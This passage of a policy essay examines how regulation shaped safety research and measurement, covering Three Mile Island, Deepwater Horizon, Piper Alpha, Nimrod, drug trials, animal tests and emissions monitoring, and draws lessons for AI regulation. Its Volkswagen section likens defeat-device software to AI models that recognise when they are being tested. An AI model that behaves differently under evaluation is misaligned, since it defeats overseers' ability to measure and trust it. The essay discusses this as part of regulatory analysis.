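Its most expensive project was the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a small working reactor in Idaho that planners had conceived in 1963 to study a large break. Saul Levine, the NRC's research director, sent the commissioners the existing schedule of LOFT tests in *ACRS Report to Congress* (Levine, 1979). The schedule ran from December 1978 to August 1986 and contained 17 tests. Fourteen simulated a main pipe breaking completely. Three simulated small breaks, and the first of those wasn't due until April 1981.

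The NRC already had evidence that small breaks deserved more attention. Its 1975 Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, estimated how likely different accidents were and found that small breaks, human errors and transients (disturbances such as a loss of feedwater) contributed heavily to the total risk. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues reviewed that study for the NRC in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (September 1978), six months before the accident. They wrote that work on these dangers was "not adequately reflected in the priorities" of either the NRC's research staff or its regulators.

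Lewis and colleagues thought the study's basic method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, including to guide research. But they also harshly criticized the study's statistics and found that it greatly understated its uncertainty. Anyone who preferred the old priorities could have used these criticisms as a reason to ignore the study.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the NRC, wrote in *Comments on the NRC Safety Research Program Budget* (1979) that design basis accidents and the rule about single failures had strongly influenced the NRC's research programme, which reflected priorities set several years earlier. Researchers had worked on what the NRC's licensing staff thought the staff needed, and few of the staff's requests showed enough concern about small breaks and transients.

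The same thing had happened in research on reactor fuel. About 60 percent of that budget went to another Idaho test reactor, where the top priority was studying sudden surges of power. The committee considered such accidents very unlikely, but Levine replied that the staff suspected the licensing requirements for them weren't cautious enough. The committee suggested that the NRC re-examine the requirements and, if it found them unnecessary, probably phase out the work.

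This is the best-documented case of displacement in these industries, because the rules, the research requests and the test schedule all survive. The displacement happened because the rules brought researchers plenty of money to study one accident very thoroughly, not because researchers had to leave their laboratories to fill in forms.

The focus on large breaks was also weakening before the accident. At the committee's *Subcommittee Meeting on Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1979) that June, Thomas Murley of the NRC's research office showed a chart from the previous year in which spending on loss-of-coolant research was due to fall after 1980. His staff had already begun to put more emphasis on other subjects. Still, he admitted that the accident had revealed "quite a few areas we haven't been addressing adequately".

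Funding was also an obstacle. At the request of Congress, the NRC had proposed a separate research programme on improving reactor safety, with $4.3 million for 1980, but the White House budget office cut this to $1 million. A researcher who wanted to study better control rooms might have had trouble getting money under any licensing rules.

### Where the money went afterwards

Within four months of the accident, the NRC's research office asked for an extra $29.8 million for 1980.

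| Area | Extra money requested (millions) |
|---|---|
| Test facilities and instruments, mainly for transients and small breaks | $8.1 |
| Damaged and melting fuel, including hydrogen | $5.6 |
| Computer models of transients, and data on each plant | $3.5 |
| Improved safety, including control room displays | $3.4 |
| Risk assessment, including $1.2 million on human error | $3.3 |
| Changes to LOFT | $2.0 |
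| Other, including earthquakes and emergency planning | $3.9 |

The committee supported a request of about this size but noted that much of the new work was meant to prevent "another TMI". It observed that engineers can fairly easily stop a past failure from happening again, but that anticipating new kinds of failure is harder. It wanted researchers to study combinations of two, three or even six mistakes. It advised that the results should probably not become new design basis accidents, because the NRC might then simply shift its focus from one accident to another.

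LOFT brought its small-break tests forward after the accident. EG&G Idaho, the contractor that ran it, carried out the first by the end of 1979 and completed the third on 7 February 1980, according to the *Quick Look Report on LOFT Nuclear Experiment L3-2*. The first had originally been due 14 months after that date. Even so, the research staff told the NRC in May 1980 that they feared their response to the accident was inadequate.

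But large-break tests soon returned to the schedule. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1980) noted that the most significant test proposed for 1982 was another large-break test, at higher power, and that no small-break tests were planned for that year.

According to the National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development*, the NRC's research budget grew from $52 million in 1975, when research on large pipe breaks dominated it, to $209 million in 1981. By 1986 it had fallen to about $108 million, and inflation made the real cut deeper. The NRC had stopped paying for the LOFT test reactor and doubled its spending on risk assessment. But the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained that the NRC also had to suspend, dilute or delay research on tools for helping operators diagnose faults and on how to judge whether a company was fit to run a plant.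 Both subjects were closely related to what had gone wrong at Three Mile Island.

Regulation brought a lot of money into reactor safety research but for years directed much of it to the wrong problems. Without the licensing rules, the LOFT test reactor might never have been built, leaving the NRC with no reactor on which to test small breaks when it finally wanted to. The researchers also worked for the government, which could change their instructions. An AI developer pays its own researchers, so a rule that makes it study the wrong danger may use up money it would have spent on another. The four main risks in the EU's Code of Practice could easily draw research away from other dangers, as large pipe breaks did in reactor safety. The Code also requires open-ended tests, which guard against this if the AI Office takes that requirement as seriously as the others.

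### Restraints that got in the way

The rules' large-break assumption also led plant owners to install massive restraints and shields around the pipes, because a pipe that snapped at reactor pressure would thrash about like a loose garden hose. The restraints and shields made it harder to inspect the pipes for cracks and exposed inspectors to more radiation. A badly fitted restraint could also put extra stress on a pipe.

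Researchers later bent and broke pipes in experiments and found that a serious crack would cause a noticeable leak long before the pipe snapped. By 1986 the NRC was changing the rule to let owners remove some of the restraints, and it acknowledged that the original assumption may have made plants less safe overall. It said this in a report meant to show Congress the value of its research, so it had a reason to emphasise what the research had achieved, though much less reason to exaggerate the faults of its own rule.

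### The industry inspects itself

The Kemeny Commission wanted strict standards for the nuclear industry from a reorganised regulator, not less regulation. Because meeting those standards wouldn't by itself guarantee safety, it also wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence".

Power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team made up of INPO staff and experts on loan from other companies. The team watches people at work, compares the plant with the best in the industry and grades it. Chief executives hear the grades in front of their peers, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that the companies put up with this because, after Three Mile Island, they believed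 another accident at any plant could ruin them all.

American reactors have performed much better since then. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Output rose from less than 60 percent of the maximum to about 90 percent. No American commercial reactor has had another meltdown.

INPO deserves only part of the credit. The NRC imposed many new requirements after the accident, and the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) describes how Congress and the agency put the safety of existing reactors ahead of licensing new ones. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces whatever safety culture the industry had to the protest movements of the 1970s, whose members learned enough engineering to find faults in particular plants. Money also mattered. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and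 Efficiency* (2012) found that when states opened their electricity markets to competition and companies bought one another's reactors, output rose by about 10 percent, mostly because the reactors were out of service less.

The absence of another American meltdown since Three Mile Island is weaker evidence of improved safety than it may seem, because a single accident is a poor basis for estimating the earlier rate. American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by 1979 and have run for more than 4,000 since. If the true rate had been one meltdown every 500 reactor-years and nothing had improved, we would expect about eight more by now, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 3,000. If the true rate was always one in 5,000 and Three Mile Island was bad luck, the chance of seeing none since is 45 percent, even with no improvement. The fall in automatic shutdowns is better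 evidence, because there were hundreds of them to count.

INPO has also missed problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant that had the warning incident in 1977, discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining was holding back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while both INPO and the NRC repeatedly inspected the plant. Outsiders can't easily judge how often INPO succeeds or fails, because it keeps its reports confidential to encourage candour.

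The arrangement may be hard for AI developers to copy. When INPO began, most electricity companies were local monopolies and lost nothing by sharing what they knew. AI developers compete for the same customers, and one may expect to gain if a rival has an accident.

### Checklists in the Gulf of Mexico

Before 2010, the Minerals Management Service regulated offshore drilling in American waters. Its inspectors checked equipment on the rigs against a standard list of "potential incidents of noncompliance". In 1990, a National Research Council committee warned that this approach could encourage operators to believe that compliance equals safety and to forget their own responsibility for safety.

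The agency encouraged but did not require companies to adopt a broader safety management system. In 2009 it proposed making parts of the system compulsory, and many companies objected. It had not finished the rule when the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling BP's Macondo well, exploded on 20 April 2010. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

The crew had just tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well would hold back the oil and gas. They lowered the pressure inside the well and watched to see if it rose again. It rose repeatedly, which meant that the well was leaking, but the team accepted a mistaken explanation for the reading and carried on. A presidential commission reported in 2011 that no regulation had required the test or specified how to interpret it. The agency had too few people with the right expertise, and it also collected royalties from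 the companies it regulated.

Managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. That record was real, but it reflected precautions against things like falls and crushed fingers, and couldn't be used to judge whether the well would hold.

The management-system rule, issued in October 2010, requires each operator to analyse hazards, control changes to its equipment and procedures, train its workers, investigate incidents and audit the whole system. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Offshore Safety and Environmental Management Systems* (2012), a new National Research Council committee warned that a "compliance mentality" could defeat this rule too. A company could produce every required document and pass a checklist inspection without changing how anyone drilled.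 The committee recommended that the regulator combine inspections and audits with performance indicators and a whistleblower programme. A second rule in 2013 brought in accredited outside auditors and gave every worker the authority to stop dangerous work.

The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, finished its investigation of the disaster in 2016 and concluded that a culture of minimal compliance persisted in the Gulf. Its main objection was that the new rules required a company to have a management system but not to show that the system had reduced risk to any particular level. In their 2023 assessment, *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk in the U.S. Gulf of Mexico*, the National Academies found real but uneven progress, with important gaps remaining.

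These reports suggest that replacing a checklist with a management-based rule doesn't by itself end a compliance culture. But they can't show how dangerous drilling in the Gulf would have been without the new rule. Blowouts on this scale are so rare that thirteen years without another is only weak evidence that the rule works.

The presidential commission also recommended that the oil industry create its own version of INPO, separate from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobbying group. The industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but put it inside the Institute.

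### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the British sector of the North Sea started a pump without knowing that an earlier shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas liquids leaked and exploded, and the fires that followed killed 167 people. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that the inspections had been "superficial to the point of being of little use" as a test of safety.

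Cullen recommended that each operator write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular installation is acceptably safe. Since 1992, British law has required operators to identify every hazard that could cause a major accident and show that they have reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. A regulator must accept the case before the platform may operate. Cullen also wanted the regulator to be independent of the department that promoted oil production, and the government moved the job to the Health and Safety Executive.

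The operator therefore has to work out for itself what could go wrong, including dangers nobody has listed. This should appeal to anyone worried about displacement, because searching for hazards is part of the compliance work. Reports of serious oil and gas leaks fell considerably over the next two decades. It is hard to tell how much safety cases contributed, because companies were also replacing old equipment and learning from one another, and there was no comparable group of platforms without safety cases. An accepted safety case could also hide neglect. After inspecting nearly 100 installations, the Health and Safety Executive reported in 2007 that many companies were maintaining their safety-critical equipment poorly.

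### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air pipe, a hazard that had been in the design for decades.

BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence drew up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. It should have caught the problem. They listed the risk of fire in that part of the aircraft, but rated it improbable after making errors about how the hot pipe worked. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the whole effort "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems handed over its work with more than 40 percent of the hazards still "open" and more than 30 percent "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer.

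Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about thirty years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe had no reason to search hard for evidence against it, so writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. He complained that military safety cases had become too long, that outside contractors too often wrote them, and that the people who flew and repaired the aircraft contributed too little. He proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would start by looking for danger.

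An offshore oil company had to convince an outside regulator, whereas the Ministry of Defence owned the Nimrod, ordered its safety case and decided whether that case was good enough. Haddon-Cave recommended an independent military aviation regulator, which the government set up in 2010. The Nimrod case shows that a safety case can become paperwork when nobody with authority is looking for its flaws, but it is weaker evidence against safety cases that a competent outsider examines.

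### What inquiries miss

An accident inquiry examines an organisation that failed, so it can't show how common the same faults are at organisations that didn't. Suppose 80 out of 100 plants have a compliance culture and it has no effect on accidents. On average, four out of five inquiries would still find a compliance culture, and their members might well conclude that it caused the accident.

Investigators also have hindsight, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were. In 1978, the nine stuck valves were a few incidents among a great many. Documents written before an accident are better evidence because nobody could have shaped them to fit it. The 1978 review by Lewis and colleagues and the old LOFT schedule both show that the NRC's priorities did not match its own best estimate of the risks, a mismatch that would have existed even without an accident.

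The inquiries found missing rules and weak enforcement, as well as the voluminous rules that critics of regulation often quote the Kemeny Commission on. At Three Mile Island, staff had broken an existing rule by leaving valves closed on the emergency water supply. Time reported that the NRC proposed a fine of $155,000, the most the law allowed. On the Deepwater Horizon, no rule governed the crucial test. Voluminous rules and weak enforcement can occur in the same organisation, since a regulator that spends its time on paperwork has less time to enforce the requirements that matter.

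GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review by Congress's auditors of eight investigations of the accident, found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but hadn't considered most of them important, given its strategy for regulating reactors. This explanation is more specific than excess paperwork, and it fits the record of the research budget. The people involved were looking for hazards, but a rule determined which hazards they treated as important.

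### Is culture a cause or a label?

An international group of nuclear experts introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The group mainly blamed the operators for breaking rules. In 1992, after learning more about the reactor, it gave much more weight to design faults, including control rods that could briefly increase the power when operators inserted them to shut the reactor down. It also extended its criticism of safety culture from the plant to the designers and regulators of the Soviet nuclear industry. The group kept its diagnosis of a poor safety culture even though its explanation of the accident had changed a great deal, which suggests that the diagnosis didn't depend very closely on the evidence.

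Investigators can usually identify more exact causes than "compliance culture". At Three Mile Island, the phrase covers a training standard that ignored small leaks and a research programme that followed licensing requests. In the Nimrod's case, it covers a false assumption, the lack of a regulator and, by Haddon-Cave's account, years of pressure to cut costs. Someone could have fixed each of these. An instruction to improve the culture, by contrast, can easily lead to more training courses and posters, which an auditor can count.

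The case for culture as a cause in its own right would be stronger if someone measured it first and then predicted which plants would have trouble. Morrow, Koves and Barnes tried this in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations* (2014), comparing survey answers from nearly 2,900 workers at 63 nuclear sites with the sites' safety records. Sites where workers described a better safety culture tended to perform better in the same year, with weaker signs of a link to performance the following year. The correlations were modest, and workers at a plant with a good record may praise its culture because of the record. The researchers also worked for the NRC and INPO, which both promote safety culture.

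The survey still makes it unlikely that culture is only a label investigators apply after an accident. It supports treating culture as a real but moderate influence on safety, but does not show whether compliance work makes culture worse. To find that out, researchers would have to survey the same workplaces before and after a new rule. No AI developer has published such a survey, though it would be cheap to run. One useful question would be how often staff had recently investigated a danger that no rule or policy required them to look for.

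## How regulation built measurement science in toxicology, drug trials and pollution monitoring

Medicine offers the best precedent for defenders of AI regulation who hope it will fund better tests. In 1960 an American company could sell a new drug with a few doctors' letters as evidence, but by 1980 it normally had to run controlled trials. Rules on air pollution also led to good instruments, but rules on toxic chemicals kept some poor tests in use for decades.

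### Medicines before 1962

A 1938 law required American drug companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that new drugs were safe, using "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable". They did not have to show that the drugs worked. In *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, Junod, an FDA historian, quotes the agency's former chief counsel, William Goodrich, who remembered the companies' evidence as "essentially a bunch of testimonials". A company doctor would give samples to a local physician, who would write back that he had tried the drug on eight patients and they had all got along fine.

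Some researchers had already developed better ways to test drugs. After the Second World War, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill had too little streptomycin, a new antibiotic, to treat every tuberculosis patient who might benefit. He and his colleagues chose at random who would get it, which also stopped doctors from picking their healthier patients for the new drug. The results, published in 1948, showed that streptomycin worked. Between the 1930s and the 1950s, Harry Gold and his colleagues at Cornell developed the double-blind trial, in which neither patient nor researcher knows who is taking the real drug, as Podolsky recounts in *The (Harry) Gold standard* (2023).

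Randomised trials are older still, according to Bothwell and Podolsky's *The Emergence of the Randomized, Controlled Trial* (2016), but few researchers ran them in the 1950s. The trade publication Clinical Trials Arena attributes this to logistical, ethical and financial difficulties. One expert estimated in 1951 that 45 percent of clinical trials had no control group.

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1958, mainly because of its prices. Companies justified them by the high cost of research, which drew attention to the research itself. Louis Lasagna, an expert on drug testing, testified that properly controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find". Then doctors discovered that thalidomide, a sedative popular in Europe, caused severe birth defects, and in 1962 Congress quickly passed a new drug law. The law required proof that drugs work, even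 though thalidomide was an effective sedative and the disaster gave no reason for that requirement.

### How a vague phrase became a scientific standard

Under the 1962 law, a company needed "substantial evidence" that its drug worked. Lawyers consider this a fairly low standard, but the evidence had to come from "adequate and well-controlled" studies, a phrase added in a last-minute compromise. Junod reports that the industry didn't appreciate the phrase's significance. The law's drafters may not have either. *RCTs and Health Policy*, part of a 1983 report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science, says they were not necessarily thinking of randomised trials.

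The FDA had to work out a definition when it applied the law to older drugs. It asked the National Academy of Sciences to evaluate more than 3,400 drugs that it had approved for safety alone, according to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. According to the National Academies' *The Drug Efficacy Study* (2013), 180 specialists in thirty panels did the work between 1966 and 1969. They used published studies, company files and their own clinical experience, though critics pointed out that clinical experience was the kind of evidence the law was meant to replace.

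When the FDA tried to remove the drugs that the panels had judged ineffective, manufacturers went to court. To avoid a formal hearing on every drug, the agency issued rules, completed in 1970, on what counted as a well-controlled study. Researchers had to state their objective, choose suitable patients, assign them to groups in a way that minimised bias, compare the results with a control and analyse them with suitable statistics. A manufacturer couldn't get a hearing unless it was reasonably likely to produce such evidence, including positive results from at least two studies. By the end of 1971, the FDA had disposed of dozens of requests and found none that justified a hearing. The review eventually removed more than 1,000 drugs and drug combinations from the market.

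The drug trial rules allowed comparisons with a placebo, another treatment, no treatment or, in some cases, the past record of similar patients, and they didn't require randomisation. This flexibility made them less likely to go out of date than a rule listing every step of an approved trial, because researchers could use better designs as they invented them.

In the early 1960s, FDA officials knew less about good trials than researchers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Veterans Administration. Robert Temple of the FDA, quoted by Bren in an agency article, said most people didn't know how to run a controlled trial when the law first required one. FDA reviewers learned partly by writing hundreds of critiques of old studies. By the late 1970s, the agency was working with outside experts and companies on guidelines for nearly 30 classes of drugs, such as those for ulcers and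 depression.

The review of older drugs has not ended. In May 2026 the FDA issued a final decision on tablets that combine two kinds of hormone. It lists five proceedings as open, and the drugs in them may stay on sale. The review also did not become routine. Undark's *A Decongestant Debate That Won't Clear Up* (2026) reports that experts see little precedent for how the FDA would systematically find and remove drugs that don't work.

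### Who paid for the trials

Companies paid for many of the trials that the law required, but public money did much to develop the method. The National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, had strongly supported randomised trials since the late 1940s, when there were few promising cancer drugs to test. *Funding for Clinical Trials*, another chapter of the OTA report, credits statisticians and other researchers in the field with the foresight to push for this. In 1979 drug companies spent about $212 million on clinical testing and NIH spent $136.2 million on 986 trials. The two figures aren't quite comparable because the companies' total includes early safety tests on volunteers, which NIH left out. Only about 60 percent of the NIH trials were randomised.

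Better testing does not necessarily produce better medicine. William Beaver, the pharmacologist credited with drafting the FDA's definition, wrote that the function of a controlled trial is "not the 'discovery' of a new drug or therapy" but separating the few real advances from the false leads. The cost of testing may have reduced discovery. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Critics replied that the number had already been falling, and that it also fell in countries without such a law. Drug regulation is therefore good evidence that a rule can improve measurement, but it does not settle whether the rule also crowds out the search for new solutions.

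### CAST, a trial in which the measure improved and patients died

A well-designed trial can also measure the wrong thing. Finding out whether patients live longer takes years, so researchers often use a *surrogate*, a quicker measurement that they expect to predict how patients will fare, such as blood pressure.

In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats. Survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the beats seemed likely to save lives. The drugs encainide and flecainide did suppress them, and the publicly funded Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also saved lives.

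CAST first tried up to three drugs on each of 2,309 patients, looking for one that suppressed their extra heartbeats. The researchers found one for 1,727 patients (75 percent), and only these patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to continue the drug or take a placebo. Every patient who received a drug in the main trial had therefore already responded to it on the surrogate measure, extra heartbeats. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months.

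| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from all causes | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The researchers stopped this part of the trial. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, called the results "especially surprising" because the patients had started with only a moderate risk of this kind of death. The researchers later stopped testing the third drug, moricizine, after excess deaths among patients who took it.

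Doctors could hardly have noticed this on their own. A doctor treating 20 such patients would have expected one or two deaths over ten months with the drugs and about one without them. Some heart patients die whatever their doctor does, and the doctor could see on every heart trace that the drug was working.

The FDA approved encainide and flecainide because controlled studies of the kind the 1962 law required had shown that they suppressed irregular heartbeats. These extra heartbeats did predict death, but it was a mistake to assume that removing them would remove the danger. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this kind of error as the causal form of Goodhart's law. The 1962 law had improved how companies tested drugs, but companies and regulators still had to choose what to measure.

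Regulators went on using surrogates after CAST, sometimes with good reason. AIDS patients could not wait years for trials to finish, and in 1992 the FDA gained explicit authority to approve drugs early based on a surrogate, usually with a follow-up study after the drug was on sale. But a study quoted by The People's Pharmacy found that most cancer drugs approved this way had not shown longer survival or better quality of life within five years. Some may still help patients, since a missing or poor follow-up study can't prove that a drug is useless.

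Standards may also have slipped more generally. The journalist Maryanne Demasi reports on an investigation that found that 73 percent of the drugs it examined had reached the market without meeting all four basic criteria for good evidence. One criterion is that the trial measured something patients care about, such as survival, so every drug approved on a surrogate alone would fail. The figure suggests that regulators can approve drugs on weak evidence even when the law sets a demanding standard, though it doesn't mean that 73 percent of the drugs don't work.

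### Animal tests that outlived their scientific standing

Toxicologists face a harder problem than drug researchers because they can't test suspected poisons on people. They have relied on animals instead, and two of their standard tests stayed in use long after many experts had lost confidence in them.

The British pharmacologist John Trevan introduced the LD50 test in 1927. Researchers give groups of animals different doses of a substance and estimate the dose that would kill half the animals. Trevan needed the test for medicines such as insulin and digitalis, whose strength varied from batch to batch. Regulators later adopted it as a general measure of how poisonous a chemical is, which suited them because it gave a single number for every substance.

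Two chemicals with the same LD50, the dose that kills half the test animals, can differ at lower doses. If both have an LD50 of 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, one might kill no animals at half that dose while the other kills a quarter. The LD50 also does not show how a chemical kills or whether a small dose causes lasting damage. Laboratories that tested the same substance often got results that differed several-fold, so using dozens of animals to calculate a precise figure made little sense.

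In 1984 the British Toxicology Society proposed a replacement for the LD50 test that used fewer animals and looked for clear signs of poisoning instead of death. Scientists tried it on 20 substances in 33 laboratories, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that sets international testing guidelines, accepted it in 1992. But the OECD didn't delete its guideline for the old test until the end of 2002. A company selling worldwide had a reason to keep producing LD50 results as long as one large country might still ask for them.

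The two-year cancer study in rats and mice had a better scientific basis. By the 1970s, the FDA generally expected companies to test any drug meant for long-term human use on two species, for the animals' whole lives, at the highest dose they could tolerate. A typical study costs millions of dollars and uses 800 animals, with 50 males and 50 females of each species in each of three dose groups and a control group.

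The doses have to be high because the groups are small. If a chemical gives cancer to one animal in a hundred, there is a 60 percent chance that none of the 50 animals in a group will get it. That rate would be a disaster in a human population, so toxicologists raise the dose until such an effect should be visible, then estimate the effect of the much lower doses that people encounter.

Estimates of human cancer risk from high-dose rodent tests may be badly wrong. Bruce Ames and Lois Gold pointed out in 1990 that about half of the chemicals tested at such doses, natural and synthetic alike, caused cancer in rodents. They suspected that the doses themselves often caused it, by injuring tissue and forcing cells to divide. The sweetener saccharin carried a cancer warning in the United States from 1977 to 2000 because it caused bladder tumours in rats, though later research traced these to a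 process that doesn't seem to occur in people. In 2001 another group compared separate rodent studies of 121 chemicals and found that they agreed on whether a chemical caused cancer only 57 percent of the time, not much better than chance.

Regulators were slow to drop the two-year rat study because they had nothing better and could compare new chemicals with decades of past results. Since 2022, international guidelines have let a drug company argue that the study would add nothing useful to the other evidence. Keeping the test so long was ossification, but it did identify some human carcinogens, and a regulator that dropped it without a replacement might have missed others.

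### Replacing the animals

In 2003 the European Union set deadlines for ending animal tests on cosmetics. It banned them on finished products in 2004 and on ingredients in 2009, and from March 2013 it banned the sale of cosmetics whose makers had relied on new animal tests anywhere in the world. Companies had ten years' notice that they would need other methods.

The European Commission set up a centre in 1991 to validate alternatives to animal tests. To validate a test, several laboratories try it on the same substances without knowing which are harmful. The organisers then check whether the laboratories' results agree with one another and with what scientists already know about each substance. In 2007, cultured human skin passed such a trial as a replacement for skin irritation tests on rabbits. L'Oréal owned one of the skin models, and the Commission's centre organised the validation.

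Scientists usually had to compare the new tests with old animal results because they had little human data. A skin model that predicted human reactions perfectly would have scored worse wherever people and rabbits react differently. The animal tests had never gone through this kind of validation.

The deadline worked much better for some problems than for others. About two years before the final ban, an expert review for the Commission concluded that no full replacement would be ready for animal tests of cancer, long-term toxicity or harm to reproduction. The ban took effect in 2013 without those replacements, although the Commission and the cosmetics industry split the cost of a €50 million research programme on long-term toxicity. Some cosmetic ingredients still undergo animal tests under the EU's separate chemicals law.

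The American government funded a broader approach. In 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and two parts of the NIH started Tox21, which the FDA later joined. It uses robots to expose human cells to around 10,000 chemicals and record signs of biological activity. In 2015 the EPA accepted a combination of 18 such tests for chemicals that mimic oestrogen, as an alternative to some older tests, including one on rats. It is harder to predict from cells in a dish whether a chemical will damage an organ over twenty years.

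American regulators have moved further from animal tests. In June 2026 the EPA added more than two dozen methods and tools to its list of alternatives, the first additions in five years, as Borst reported in *Zeldin revives push to phase out animal testing* (2026). The agency has revived a goal of ending animal testing by 2035. In July the House of Representatives passed a bill to make the FDA fully carry out an earlier law on alternatives, according to Ripon Advance's *House advances Carter's bipartisan bill to reduce animal testing in drug development* (2026).

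The FDA issued its own rule in September. According to the FDA (2026), the rule replaces terms such as "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests" but neither bans animal studies nor changes the standard of evidence. Congress had adopted the same wording nearly four years earlier, in December 2022, a delay that Rise for Animals' *FDA Wants to Drop "Animal" from Its Rules. Let's Lock It In* (2026) notes. Practice had started to change sooner. RAPS's *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* describes early effects of a separate FDA plan and continuing difficulty in getting other countries to accept the same methods.

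### Measuring sulphur in the chimney

Pollution from a power station is easier to measure, because the harmful gas goes up a chimney. In 1990 Congress created a market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, with each permit covering one ton. The market would not have worked if power companies could guess their own emissions, so the law required continuous monitors on the chimneys.

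The calculation is simple:

emissions per hour = constant × concentration of the gas × volume of gas flowing out

Each hour, a large coal-fired unit might release 70 million cubic feet of gas containing 1,000 parts per million of sulphur dioxide. That is 5.8 tons of sulphur dioxide, so the unit would use about six permits an hour.

Power companies bought and ran the monitors, and the EPA wrote the rules for checking them. At least once or twice a year, testers compare each monitor's readings with nine or more measurements taken by a separate reference method. The two must normally agree to within 10 percent. A company whose monitor agrees to within 7.5 percent can test once a year instead of twice, which gives companies a reason to buy better instruments.

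The EPA's rules for missing data give companies a reason to keep their monitors working. If a monitor rarely fails, the company may fill a short gap with the average of the readings on either side. As failures become more common, it must fill the gaps with higher and higher figures, and eventually with the most the unit could emit. A company whose monitor often fails therefore has to use extra permits. Hospitals and AI developers that have to report incidents often face the opposite incentive. An AI regulator could likewise assume the worst about any period in which a developer had not kept adequate records of what its agents did.

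The monitors did not lead directly to better ways of removing sulphur. As Calel and Dechezleprêtre noted, patents for sulphur removal fell after the permit market began. But the economist David Popp found in 2003 that inventions from the 1990s did more than earlier ones to increase the share of sulphur that equipment could remove. Under the older rules, a new plant gained nothing by removing more than the required share, whereas under the permit market every extra ton removed was worth money.

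### The car that recognised its test

For many years, European regulators tested a new car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds lasting about 20 minutes. American regulators ran a similar test with a different sequence. Manufacturers knew the sequences in advance.

Volkswagen wrote software that detected emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. During a test, the engine ran in a mode that kept nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, within the limit. On the road, the software switched to a mode that emitted far more. AI models that can tell when they are being tested create a similar problem for regulators, though nobody has to program this ability deliberately.

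The discovery depended on instruments small enough to carry in a car, which regulators had also helped bring about. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines settled American charges that their engines polluted more on the motorway than in the official test. The settlement required them to measure emissions on the road, and engineers at West Virginia University developed a portable system to do it.

In 2013 the university tested three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, on a grant of about $50,000. The council expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. Instead, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that the instruments weren't to blame. California's air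 regulator, which had its own laboratory, investigated the results for more than a year, until Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The European Commission's research centre had also published road tests, in 2011, in which diesel cars emitted several times the limit. The Commission started work on an official road test that year, and governments approved the first part in May 2015, four months before the scandal broke. Since 2017, new models have had to pass a 90- to 120-minute drive through towns and countryside and on motorways with instruments attached.

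Governments weakened the new test at the same time by letting cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit at first, and about 1.5 times from 2020, partly to allow for errors in the portable instruments. Diesels approved under the road test were still much cleaner than earlier ones. The regulator had the evidence four years before the scandal, so the obstacle was a lack of political support for using it rather than a lack of measurement science.

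### How AI compares

In the successful cases, regulators employed scientists or could call on them, someone could count the harm, new methods had a route to acceptance, and public money paid for part of the work. These conditions come from a few well-known cases, so they are only a rough guide to what makes a rule succeed.

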